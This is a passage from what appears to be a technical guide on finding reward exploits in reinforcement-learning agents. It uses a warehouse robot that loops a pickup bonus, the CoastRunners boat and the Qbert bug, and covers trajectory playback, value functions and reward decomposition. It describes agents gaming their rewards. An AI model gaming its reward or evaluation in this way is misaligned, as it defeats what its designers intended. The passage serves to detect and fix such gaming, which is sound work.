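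In the warehouse, a pickup bonus of 0.5 makes the loop unattractive, but the designers would have to know how fast the loop earns reward to choose that number. Verma's argument that adjusting weights only moves an exploit somewhere else, because the terms still add reward independently, is therefore too strong for this case. Verma's gate avoids the guesswork by withholding the behaviour terms when the answer is wrong. The model did worse in a comparison run without the gate. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since two evaluations of the same gated model gave average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma could not reconcile them.

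With a gated reward, the warehouse robot would get the pickup bonus only once the parcel reached the dock. The loop would then earn −10, and eight deliveries would still earn 86. But an untrained robot would get no bonus for its first pickups. Verma gives the same warning about hard tasks, where the policy learns nothing from the gated terms if almost no attempt succeeds.

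## Watching trajectories next to their rewards

The designers know from the log of reward terms that the robot collects a pickup bonus every second step. They don't yet know what it is doing when it collects the bonus, and the quickest way to find out is to play back some episodes with the rewards shown alongside.

### Which episodes to watch

The highest-return episode usually shows an exploit most clearly, so it makes sense to watch it first. But it gives little idea of how often the exploit happens. Randomly sampled episodes give a better estimate, though a small sample can miss the exploit.

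*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes an extreme case from the Atari game Qbert. One trained network found a bug worth nearly a million points, yet it scored low in 22 of 30 evaluation runs that differed only in their starting conditions. Someone watching three runs picked at random would have had a 38% chance of missing the bug, and someone watching only the median run would have missed it.

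The average return can also mislead in such cases. One Qbert network in the study had a mean score of 263,242 and a standard deviation of 433,050. Eight scores near 970,000 and 22 of a few thousand would produce roughly those figures. If the scores were split that way, no run scored near the mean. Plotting all the returns is therefore worthwhile before choosing which episodes to watch. A useful selection is the top episode, one near the median and a few at random.

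The designers should also watch the first checkpoint after a jump in return. In the warehouse, that is the 75% checkpoint, where the robot stops delivering after 50 steps and heads for bay 3. A recording from this checkpoint is in some ways more useful than one of the finished policy, because it shows the robot stop doing a job it can already do.

### Lining up the frames and the rewards

At every step, the designers save the rendered picture, the robot's position, its action and the value of each reward term under the same step number. During playback, they show the picture above a plot of each reward term, with a marker at the current step.

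The numbering of pictures and rewards needs care, because a reward arrives after the action that earned it, so some software stores it with the next picture. In a two-step loop, every bonus would then appear to come from putting the parcel back instead of lifting it, and the designers might look for the fault in the wrong piece of code.

For the finished policy, the pickup trace is flat for 20 steps while the robot walks. It jumps to 2 at step 21, drops to 0 at step 22, and keeps alternating until the end. In the video, the robot lifts a parcel at bay 3 each time the trace jumps.

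Anyone watching will recognize the loop within seconds. They can also see that the parcel number never changes, so the robot is handling the same parcel repeatedly rather than ninety different ones. The rule that each parcel earns the bonus only once must have failed.

The video does not show why, because the "already paid" flag is a variable in the scoring code. The designers have not logged the flag, but if they did, they would see it reset each time the parcel returns to the shelf. They would still not know whether the same thing happens at other bays, because this policy never puts a parcel down anywhere else.

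### Counting visits and finding cycles

Counting the steps spent at each location can reveal the same loop without hours of watching video. The robot spends 180 of its 200 steps at bay 3. A good policy would spend about eight steps at all the bays combined, one for each pickup. A long stay can have a legitimate cause, such as waiting for a busy dock to clear, so the designers should also add up the reward earned at each location. Here, every point the robot earns for pickups comes from bay 3.

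To find cycles, investigators can write the episode as a string of letters, with W for a step of walking, L for lifting a parcel and P for putting it back. The string is twenty Ws followed by ninety repetitions of LP. A search for `(LP){5,}`, which matches five or more LPs in a row, finds the loop.

Wang, Gou and colleagues built this kind of search into *DQNViz*, a tool for studying agents that play Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Users type a pattern of actions or rewards, such as moving right and then left at least five times, and the tool finds the matches and replays the video. In an unsuccessful training run, the researchers found the agent hesitating on the spot or repeating the same movements.

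They then had a program watch for such patterns and break them up with random actions. Over 25,000 game steps, the agent earned 4,899 points with 503 random actions, averaged over ten runs. Choosing 2% of actions at random earned 3,781 points with about as many random actions, and choosing 5% earned 4,199 with 1,269. The search evidently found loops that affected the score, although these loops lowered it rather than inflating it.

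A policy that does the task as intended can also repeat itself. A warehouse delivery is a cycle of about 25 steps, but each cycle leaves one more parcel at the dock, whereas the pickup loop leaves every parcel where it was. The most suspicious cycles are therefore those in which the recorded state goes back to its starting point while the cumulative reward keeps rising.

When episodes differ a lot, grouping similar ones can reduce the number to watch. *Learning from the Test* (2026) does this for episodes that start from states known to trigger faults. Each episode begins as its own group, and the program repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one remains. The user then chooses how far apart two groups must be to count as different. The study tried cut-offs of 10%, 20% and 30% of the largest distance at which two groups were merged.

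On MountainCar, a small task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, this gave three or four groups, so a person could easily watch one episode from each. On Walker2D, where the agent controls a two-legged body, it gave hundreds even at the loosest cut-off.

### Tools that link pictures and rewards

*Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL* (Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider, 2020) describes Vizarel, a tool for inspecting saved policies. A researcher loads a policy, runs it for a number of episodes and views the results in linked panels. Hovering over a point in a plot shows the image from that moment. Vizarel can also plot each reward term separately, which Deshpande and colleagues suggest could help people design rewards that are harder to exploit.

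They did not test that suggestion. Their worked example is a simulated running robot with erratic value estimates, which they trace to the learning algorithm and not to the reward. They also give one piece of advice that applies to the warehouse, which is to run enough episodes to cover the range of possible states, since the states covered limit what later inspection can find.

Metz, Bykovets and colleagues (2023), in *VISITOR*, tested a similar tool on people. It plots reward over time, shows the picture for any chosen step and draws a map on which similar states lie close together. Eight machine-learning experts used it to study agents playing Atari games:

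| Game | What the experts had to notice | Experts who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Main events, such as the ball breaking through the wall | 8 of 8 |
| Breakout | The paddle narrowly missing balls it should have caught | 6 of 8 |
| Seaquest | The trained agent had learned to refill its oxygen | 4 of 5 |
| Seaquest | Refilling depends on collecting divers | 2 of 5 |
| MsPacman | The reward had stopped growing, and why | 6 of 6 |

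None of the agents had a planted exploit, so the study is only indirect evidence. Still, the Seaquest results resemble the warehouse problem. Most of the experts saw what the agent did, but most missed the rule of the game that made it possible.

The simplest parts of the tool proved the most useful. The experts navigated with the reward curve, the pictures and a time slider, but many struggled to interpret the map of states until the researchers redesigned it. Before trying the tool, they had said that studying an agent's behaviour often meant just watching videos. Researchers have developed few alternatives. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and finds only 13 that explain a particular sequence of steps, compared with 54 that explain which features of a situation led to a single action.

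### The CoastRunners boat and the Qbert bug

The best-known exploit on video comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course, and the game does not directly reward progress around it. OpenAI's researchers assumed a high score would mean finishing the race. Their agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more than human players on average.

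The video shows that the agent scored 20% above the human average by circling, although good racing could easily have produced the same score. It also shows that the targets reappear, which makes the exploit possible. Krakovna and colleagues count the points for targets as a bonus for partial progress in their DeepMind post (2020), so these points serve the same role as the warehouse's pickup bonus. The video alone can't establish that circling earns more points than racing. That requires comparing the agent's score with what a completed race can earn, as OpenAI did.

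The Qbert study has two more cases. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained their networks with an evolution strategy, a method that tries hundreds of randomly altered copies of a network and averages the best ones. In one solution, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to finish the level. It waits until an enemy is next to it, then jumps off the platform, and the enemy follows. The agent loses a life, but killing the enemy earns enough points for a new one, so it keeps repeating the trick. A viewer can work out the whole exploit from the screen because it follows from the game's rules about enemies, points and extra lives.

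The solution that triggers the bug is much harder to explain. The agent completes the first level and then jumps from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game doesn't advance to the next level, the platforms start to blink, and the score rises rapidly. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could see roughly when the game broke, but they wrote that they did not know why. Repairing it would require knowing which jumps or what timing triggered the bug, and the recording doesn't make that clear.

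### The Reward Design Agent experiments

People can't watch every policy when a program is testing dozens of draft rewards. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, can watch some of them instead. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, compared this approach with Eureka, which revises rewards using statistics for each term.

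Their system gives a written instruction to GPT-5, which splits it into subtasks and writes several candidate rewards with terms for those subtasks. After training a policy on each candidate, the system records three episodes. GPT-5 receives images from an episode together with the value of every reward term at each step. It marks each subtask as failed, partly successful or successful, and explains why. The system keeps the candidate with the best average mark, and GPT-5 uses the explanations to revise the subtasks and the reward code. The system runs this cycle five times.

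Eureka used the same model, instructions and computing budget, but revised its rewards from numbers alone. Lee and colleagues compared the final policies on success and alignment. Success meant passing the benchmark's own test, such as getting a box to its target. Alignment meant following the instruction on how to do the task. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored alignment from videos on a five-point scale. The tasks were 12 fairly short ones for a robot arm, from the ManiSkill benchmark, and four longer ones for a whole humanoid body, from HumanoidBench.

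| Benchmark | Source of the reward | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill | Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| ManiSkill | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| ManiSkill | People (several terms) | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| HumanoidBench | Reward Design Agent | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| HumanoidBench | Eureka | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| HumanoidBench | People (several terms) | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On the short tasks, term statistics did nearly as well as watching trajectories. On the humanoid tasks, watching greatly changed the policies' behavior but did not help them reach the goal more often. Eureka's humanoid, for instance, delivered a package by throwing it, although the instruction was to push it.

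Lee and colleagues then added the parts of their system to Eureka one at a time. They did this on two tasks, plugging in a charger and pushing the package, with three training runs for each.

| System | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Plus starting each round from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Plus analysis of recorded episodes | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Plus division into subtasks (the full system) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

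The jump from 0.35 to 0.82 is the strongest evidence here that watching episodes helps repair a reward. It probably overstates the usual benefit, since Eureka did much worse on these two tasks than on either benchmark as a whole. The step that showed GPT-5 the images also gave it the reward terms at each moment of the episode, so the jump is better evidence for watching episodes next to their rewards than for watching them alone.

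In an early round of the package task, the policy reached the target every time but had an alignment score of only 0.30, because the humanoid was leaning its torso against the box. GPT-5 used both kinds of information, describing the leaning from the images and citing the low hand-contact term (0.14 at step 35 and 0.25 at step 40). It concluded that the rewards for moving the box outweighed the reward for using the hands. The new code made the reward for moving the box depend on contact with both hands, and after further rounds alignment rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

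GPT-5's diagnosis of the charger task is less convincing. The robot picked up the charger, carried it to the socket and hovered there without plugging it in. GPT-5's analysis of the episode attributed this to reward terms that had levelled off near the socket, so that pushing further added almost no reward until the plug was fully in. That sounds plausible, but the notes on the revised code attribute the failure to a position term that gave almost no reward from more than a few centimetres away. This second explanation is hard to reconcile with a robot already collecting a high position reward at the socket. Lee and colleagues did not plant a known flaw, so there is no known answer to check either diagnosis against.

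The alignment scores come from a model, and such models can score robot videos inaccurately. *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, a 2026 study, trained a policy on a vision-language model's ratings of whether the policy had completed a task. The ratings improved during training, but the policy never succeeded. Lee and colleagues sensibly used one model to revise the rewards and another to score the results, though both came from OpenAI and may make some of the same mistakes.

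The score of 0.08 they report for the human-written reward on the package task is also inconsistent with their scale. They say they divided the average mark out of five by five, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible score, so either the score or the description must be wrong.

### What viewers miss

Rare exploits are easy to miss. If an exploit occurs in 1% of episodes, someone who watches 20 random episodes has an 18% chance of seeing it, and would need to watch 299 for a 95% chance. Sorting episodes by return helps only if the exploit raises the return noticeably. Programs can also choose clips using the policy's value estimates.

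Skipping frames can also hide behavior. Lee and colleagues gave 20 images at a time to GPT-5. Twenty evenly spaced frames from the warehouse episode would be ten steps apart. The pickup loop repeats every two steps, so every sampled frame at bay 3 would show the robot at the same point in the loop, and it would appear to be standing still. The Atari agents in the Qbert study chose an action once every four frames, so a recording with one frame per action could leave out most of what happened on the screen.

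Even a complete video leaves out much of what matters in robot control. The humanoid in the package task has 69 joint angles, and a viewer can't judge from the video how firmly its hands are pressing on a box. Plots of contact and joint positions help, but someone has to decide which plots to look at.

The hardest exploits to spot look like good work. Suppose the warehouse code gave the pickup bonus again whenever the robot carried a parcel past bay 3. The robot could make real deliveries by a sensible route and collect extra points on the way. The video would look fine, and only the pickup trace would reveal the exploit, by showing a spike when the robot was not lifting anything. If the code instead gave 20 points for each delivery to one side of the dock and 10 for the other, the spikes would come at the right times, and the designers would have to notice that some were twice as high as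 others.

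## Reading the value function, whole and by reward term

The recordings show what the robot does in the episodes that the designers ran. A value function can also estimate future reward for states and actions that never came up in those episodes. Many training algorithms learn a value function as a second network, called the critic, and use its estimates to improve the policy. If the designers saved the critic, they can plot its output.

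### Value over an episode and over the map

Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the robot's observations don't include the time step. The critic then gives the same estimate for the same observation at step 30 and at step 190. Suppose also that the training code treats the 200-step limit as an interruption, so the critic estimates the return as if the episode never ended.

At bay 3, with the parcel on the shelf, the robot gains 1.95 points by lifting the parcel and loses 0.05 by putting it back. It is then where it began, so the value of this state satisfies

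V = 1.95 − 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.99² × V

which gives V = 95.5. At the start of the episode, 20 steps away, discounting and the time cost bring this down to about 77. A plot of V over the episode therefore rises from 77 to 95.5 as the robot walks to bay 3. After that it alternates between 95.5, with the parcel on the shelf, and 94.5, with the parcel in hand.

If the policy delivered a parcel every 25 steps, V would instead follow a sawtooth, climbing to about 48 just before each delivery and dropping to about 38 just after it. Even the fastest legitimate policy, which needs 18 steps for a trip to the nearest bay and back, could not raise V above about 66. A value of 95.5 therefore cannot come from deliveries unless the critic is wrong.

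The designers map V by placing the simulated robot, carrying a parcel, on each square of the floor and colouring the square by its value. V is highest at bay 3 and falls with distance from there, to about 76 at the dock. If the policy made deliveries, V would peak at the dock, where the robot is one step from earning 10 points.

If the broken flag failed at every bay, the robot could run its loop at the nearest one, eight steps from the dock, and V at the start would be about 88 instead of 77. The longer walk to bay 3 suggests that the nearest bay doesn't give reward repeatedly, but this is weak evidence because training may have settled on bay 3 by chance.

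A peak on the map marks where the critic predicts reward, but the policy may be heading somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues found this mismatch in CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Their critic gave much higher values at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When they let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent kept going in all 114 cases. They had changed the level after training, so the result is little evidence about a policy in its usual environment. It does mean that designers who rearrange the warehouse should watch where the robot goes and not rely on the map.

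### Prediction errors

During training, the critic compares each estimate with what happens one step later. The difference is the prediction error, or temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward for the step and s′ is the state that follows s. A positive error means the step went better than the critic estimated.

In the finished warehouse policy, the errors at bay 3 are close to zero. When the robot lifts the parcel, for example, δ is 1.95 + 0.99 × 94.5 − 95.5, which is about 0. The critic has learned to predict the repeated bonus, so a search for large errors after training would miss the exploit.

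Errors from earlier in training are more useful. The first time the robot put a parcel back at bay 3 and lifted it again, the bonus could have produced an error of up to 2 points. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching tool that logs the error at every step on a five-by-five grid. In one exercise, students find the first large positive error and explain where it occurred. The warehouse designers could do the same if they had kept the training log, although random exploration also produces many harmless errors.

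Large errors at the end of an episode usually have a different cause. If the code treated step 200 as a real ending, after which no more reward is possible, the critic would still give a high estimate on the last step because its input doesn't include the time step. The error could be as large as −94. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a value loss that explodes near the end of episodes as a sign of a bug in how the code handles endings, and suggests checking the masks that indicate when an episode is over.

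The designers can also compare V with the discounted reward the robot goes on to collect. When it reaches bay 3 with 180 steps left, the critic's estimate is 95.5, but the robot collects only about 80. With 20 steps left, it collects about 17. This gap comes from the hidden clock, not the broken flag.

### Bad reward or poor exploration

An agent may behave strangely because that behaviour earns the most reward, or because it failed to learn something better. Jueng's grid shows how value estimates distinguish the two cases. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, and falling into a pit normally earns -10. If students change the pit reward to +5, the agent starts going into pits, and the new reward seems to be the cause.

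With Jueng's discount factor of 0.95, exact calculation shows that the nearest pit is worth about 4.0 points from the start and the goal about 6.4. The best policy still goes to the goal, so the agent enters pits because it has explored too little. When the pit reward is +20, the agent also enters pits, but the pit is worth about 16.9 and the reward is the cause.

In the warehouse, the loop still has a higher discounted return from the start than honest deliveries (about 77 against 38), so more exploration would not stop the robot from looping. Jueng could calculate the best policy exactly because the grid has only 25 squares. In a large simulator, the designers have to use the best policy they can write or train.

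### When the reward should arrive

A single value doesn't show when the reward will come. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can go up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two routes have Q-values of 3.26 and 3.52. These are close, although the first route gives all its reward at the end and the second gives some at almost every step.

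Their method, temporal reward decomposition, replaces the single estimate with a list:

Q(s, a) = E[Rₜ] + γE[Rₜ₊₁] + … + γᴺ⁻¹E[Rₜ₊ₙ₋₁] + remainder

where the subscript n in the last term stands for N, the number of future steps listed separately. The remainder covers everything later. For the drone, the list is 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 for the coins and 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 for the chest.

The network needs one output for each entry in the list. Its training target is the next state's list shifted by one place, so the reward expected five steps from now should match the reward expected four steps from the next state, after discounting. Towers and colleagues found that training only the total did not recover the separate entries, which makes sense because many different lists have the same total.

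For the warehouse robot at bay 3, the undiscounted list would be 1.95, −0.05, 1.95, −0.05 and so on. A policy that made deliveries would instead have one spike of about 2 and one of about 10 in every 25 steps. The designers could therefore see from a single state that the reward pattern repeats every two steps, without running the episode forward.

A regular rhythm, like the cycles in the recordings, is not suspicious in itself. Towers and colleagues saw predicted rewards every eight or nine steps in the Atari game Space Invaders and every 15 steps in Breakout. Both fit normal play, since the agent can shoot an alien or break a brick only every so often. The warehouse rhythm is suspicious because delivering a parcel takes more than two steps.

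To obtain these lists, Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents with the larger output. The new agents scored about as well as the old ones on three games, for example 399 against 387 on Breakout. Retraining is a drawback for diagnosis, though, because the new policy may not use the exploit in the same way.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo et al., 2025) avoids this by learning the estimates for a fixed policy. The method can also estimate what would follow an action the policy would not choose. It has no remainder term, so the list leaves out everything after its last step. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the missing part can be as large as γᴴ/(1 − γ), where H is the number of steps covered. With γ = 0.99 and H = 40, that is 67 out of a possible 100. In the warehouse, 40 steps would cover only about a third of the value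 at bay 3, but would still include 20 rounds of the loop.

The same method works for any quantity that the designers can define at each step. If they already suspected repeated bonuses, they could use it to estimate the probability that the robot will lift a parcel that has already earned its bonus. At bay 3, this probability would be close to 1 at every second step.

### One value function per reward term

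The list in time still mixes the reward terms together. A component value function counts the reward from one term only. Because the terms add up to the reward, the component values add up to the total:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

where c runs over the terms and each Q_c already includes the term's weight. All the components must describe the same policy, the one trained on the total reward.

For lifting the parcel at bay 3, the components are:

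| Term | Component value |
|---|---|
| Pickups | 100.5 |
| Time | −5.0 |
| Deliveries | 0 |
| Total | 95.5 |

The log of reward terms had already shown that the points over a whole episode came from pickups. Component values also divide future reward by term, but they do so for each state and action, including actions the robot never took.

The values for each reward term can also be drawn as maps, which show where the policy expects reward from that term. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) does this for a robot arm that had to pick up objects of a certain shape in a certain order of colours. It produces one map for shape and another for colour, each laid over the camera image. In the warehouse, the pickup map would peak at bay 3, the time map would be flat, and the delivery map would be blank along the robot's usual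 route.

Like the recordings, component values do not show why the policy earns reward where it does. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) criticizes component values in general because they don't reveal which features of the state the estimates depend on.

### Three ways to learn the components

Each method updates a component after every step by moving Q_c(s, a) towards

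r_c + γQ_c(s′, a′)

where r_c is the reward from term c. The methods differ in the next action, a′, that they assume.

| Method | Next action in the update | Policy that the values describe |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposed SARSA | The action the agent takes, even if random | The policy as it behaved while exploring |
| Hybrid reward architecture | The best action for that term alone | A different policy for each term |
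| Decomposed Q-learning | The best action for all terms together | The policy that maximizes the total reward |

Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues designed the hybrid reward architecture to speed up learning (*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). Each reward term usually depends on only part of the state, so its value function is easier to learn. Their agent scored above human level at Ms. Pac-Man, but the value functions for individual terms are unreliable as explanations.

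In the warehouse, for example, the pickup component for lifting a parcel at bay 3 would be 100.5, calculated as if the robot then starts the loop. The delivery component would be about 49, calculated as if the robot makes deliveries as fast as possible. The time component would be about −0.1, calculated as if the robot crashes on the next step, which ends the episode and avoids all further time penalties. The total is about 149, which no policy can earn.

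*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent with a hybrid architecture in a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure. The agent stood directly below a treasure chest and walked into the wall until time ran out. Its value estimates, split by reward term, included expected gold for every action except the one that took the treasure. The gold values rested on the assumption that the agent could still go and collect gold, although it never did.

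Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that decomposed Q-learning converges to the right component values when the program stores a separate number for every state and action. The proof does not cover neural networks, but in their grid world, the networks trained with decomposed Q-learning and decomposed SARSA came very close to the exact values, while the hybrid architecture stayed far off.

### Fitting components to a finished policy

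Most teams will not have trained with separate components, but they can learn them afterwards without retraining the policy. They run the frozen policy, record every reward term and train a network with one output per term. Because the policy is frozen, a′ is the action it takes in s′.

The data must include actions that the policy would normally avoid, or the network will have to extrapolate their values. The designers can save a state and, for each action they want to compare, force that action from the saved state, return control to the policy and add up the discounted reward from each term. With a discount factor of 0.99, it takes about 460 steps for a reward's weight to fall below 1%, so the designers should lift the 200-step limit for these runs.

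A value network fitted after training estimates what the policy will earn, but doesn't reproduce the estimates of the critic that guided training. If the original critic greatly overestimated an action's value, and the policy learned the action as a result, the new network will give a lower, more accurate value. A large difference between the two values is useful evidence that the critic, not the reward, caused the behaviour.

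### Comparing two actions

Juozapaitis and colleagues explain a choice between two actions by subtracting their component values:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A reward difference explanation shows the differences between two actions' values as a bar chart, with one bar per reward term. Suppose the robot is at bay 3 holding the parcel, and the designers compare putting it back with taking a step towards the dock.

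| Term | Put it back | Step towards the dock | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickups | 99.5 | 97.5 | +2.0 |
| Time | −5.0 | −5.0 | 0 |
| Deliveries | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 94.5 | 92.5 | +2.0 |

The pickup bar accounts for the whole preference. It is short because a step towards the dock delays the loop by only two steps. The policy takes over again after that step, so the robot turns round, goes back to bay 3 and resumes the loop. The delivery bar is missing because this policy never makes a delivery, so deliveries are worth 0 for every action at bay 3.

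Because the bars don't show what the robot gives up, the designers also need component values for a different policy. If the robot carried this parcel to the dock and then made a delivery every 25 steps, deliveries would be worth about 37, pickups about 6 and time −5, for a total of 38. The loop's total is 94.5, so the reward favours it over the deliveries the designers wanted.

A full chart becomes hard to read when there are many reward terms. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the bars needed to justify the choice. Suppose three terms favour the chosen action by 6, 5 and 1 points, and two count against it by 4 and 3. The disadvantages total 7, and the smallest set of advantages that exceeds 7 is 6 and 5, so the explanation drops the 1.

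The explanation then includes enough disadvantages to show that both advantages were necessary. Without the 5-point advantage, only 6 points would remain, so the disadvantages must total more than 6, which requires both the 4 and the 3. In the warehouse, only one term differs between the actions, so the explanation can't be shortened.

Checking that the bars add up to the difference in total value catches simple mistakes. In one example from the robot-arm study, the chosen cube has component values of 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape, while another cube has 0.577 and 0.426. The differences should be −0.02 and +0.09, but the text prepared for a language model gives the second as −0.09, which would make the chosen cube worse on both colour and shape.

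### What practitioners found with component values

The closest published case to the warehouse problem is Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent must land a spacecraft gently. The reward has terms for landing safely, crashing and using fuel, and shaping terms for speed, angle, leg contact and distance from the pad. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents that landed well, but were surprised to find from the component values that the shaping terms determined nearly every choice. Even close to the ground, where crashing should have been the main concern, the terms for speed and distance from the pad determined the action.

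This tells designers which terms the policy depends on, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong, since the agents landed safely. Shaping terms also don't always produce large bars. If a term has the potential-based form described earlier and the final potential contributes nothing, its discounted sum from state s is −Φ(s) whatever the robot does next, so its bar is zero in every comparison. Component values therefore avoid the false alarm that such a term can cause in a log of undiscounted rewards.

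MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the method to continuous actions, such as how hard to fire an engine. They measure a term's influence by how much the direction of improvement for the action changes when they remove that term:

influence of term i = λ‖∇ₐQ − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ‖

Here Q₋ᵢ is the total without term i, ∇ₐ is the slope with respect to the action, and λ is a step size. Since the terms add up, the expression equals the steepness of term i's component value. A term can have a large value and almost no influence if its value is the same whatever the agent does. In the warehouse, the time penalty is such a term, at −5 for every action.

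MacGlashan and colleagues also found that shaping terms kept a large influence in Lunar Lander throughout training, and suggested that the agent might rely on them too much. The critic's predictions for most reward terms matched the rewards that followed, but its prediction for the landing bonus stayed flat at the end of the episode. They traced this to the simulator, which waits many steps after touchdown before giving the bonus. The agent's observations don't change during the wait, so the critic had no information about how soon the bonus would come. When they added a measure of how long the spacecraft had been still, the predictions improved markedly.

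In that case, a mismatch in one component led them to a specific feature of the simulator. The feature was a delay rather than a loophole, and the agent was already landing successfully, but the same method might work on an exploit. The component identifies the reward term, and the moment its prediction goes wrong shows where to look. The warehouse critic would show no such mismatch for the flag, because it predicts the repeated bonuses correctly.

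Learning the components during training can make the policy worse. The simplest version of MacGlashan and colleagues' method did significantly worse than the standard algorithm over eight tasks, and matched it only after they changed how the method handled paired critics and balanced the terms. Fitting the components after training avoids this risk. Neither study planted an exploit for people to find. So far, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) have only proposed a direct comparison on agents with known faults, in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*.

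### A test with 124 non-experts

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested whether component values help people understand an agent. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science or had taken an AI course, to watch an agent play a simple strategy game. The agent had to attack one of four objects each turn. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends.

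The first of four groups saw only the game and the score. The second also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that affect the network's output. The third instead saw reward bars, which show the component values for each possible action, and the fourth saw both the maps and the bars. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

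People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither explanation alone led to a significant improvement over the control group. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did better than those who had not (p = 0.012). The evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

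The trained agent appeared never to attack a friendly unit unless it had no other option, yet its component values included large penalties for harming friends, often even for attacks on enemies. Anderson and colleagues called this distorted fear paranoia. Nobody could have seen it from the agent's actions alone, and only eight of the 124 participants noticed it, all of whom had seen reward bars.

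The learning method caused this. The agent used decomposed SARSA and chose some actions at random during training, so it sometimes hit its friends by accident. Its value estimates included the penalty for future accidents, even though the random actions stopped after training. The bars let people see that the estimates were odd, but the researchers had to investigate the algorithm to find out why.

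Those eight people were also a small share of everyone who had the bars, roughly one in eight. Designers who know the reward would probably do better than students new to the game, but the study did not test designers. The paranoia was an error in the values rather than an exploit, so the result is indirect evidence for the warehouse problem.

More information did not always help. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations made the worst predictions and the control group made the best. Some tried to consider every map and bar, when a simple rule such as attacking the weakest enemy would have given the right answer. At every decision, having both explanations added more time than the sum of what each added alone. People with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other groups combined. Anderson and colleagues suggest offering explanations on demand. The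 designers could start with the one or two largest bars at a state they already find suspicious.

### When the estimates mislead

A critic is most accurate in states the policy visits often. After 50,000 training episodes on Jueng's grid, the learned values led to a best action in 98.5% of states on average. The remaining mistakes were in squares far from the start that the agent rarely reached. It therefore helps to put a map of visits next to the value map and ignore bright patches where the agent has hardly been.

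Under the finished policy, the warehouse robot never stands at the dock with a parcel. The critic's estimate for that state may be left over from when the robot still made deliveries, or it may be a guess from similar states. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, policies trained only on recorded data are especially prone to such errors, since the critic may overvalue actions missing from the data and lead the policy to choose them. An action can then look like an exploit on the value map but earn nothing when the robot tries it.

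Some errors are visible in the components but not in the total. Juozapaitis and colleagues found large positive values for terms that could only take points away, such as the penalty for high speed in Lunar Lander. They traced the problem to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights. It had produced small positive values early in training, which later updates built on and enlarged. MacGlashan and colleagues saw positive values for crashing and fixed them by capping the estimate at zero. The fix made the values easier to interpret but did not change how well the policy learned.

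The values are also in the units of the reward the learner received. If the training code caps each reward at 1, the critic gives about 48 at bay 3 instead of 95.5. Without the cap, an honest policy is also worth about 48 just before a delivery, so designers who forgot about the cap might see nothing unusual.

Finally, the policy may have been trained without a usable critic. The evolution strategy that produced the Qbert agents has no value function. Other methods have a critic but improve the policy mainly from the rewards that follow its actions, and MacGlashan and colleagues warn that component values are then less closely tied to the policy's decisions. In either case, the designers can fit a value function after training, but it will average over everything that might happen, so it can mislead in the same way as the mean Qbert score.

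## Selecting critical states and highlights

A value function assigns a number to every state the robot passes through, but there are far more states than anyone could inspect. Several methods use such numbers to select a few moments worth watching. The best known, HIGHLIGHTS, selects states where the choice of action matters most. This helps people judge an agent's skill, but it selects the wrong moments in the warehouse.

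### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

A self-driving car nearing its motorway exit is in an important state, because missing the exit means a long detour. The state is unimportant if the car is choosing between two streets that lead to the same place in the same time.

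The program runs the trained policy for a number of episodes and keeps a short list of states:

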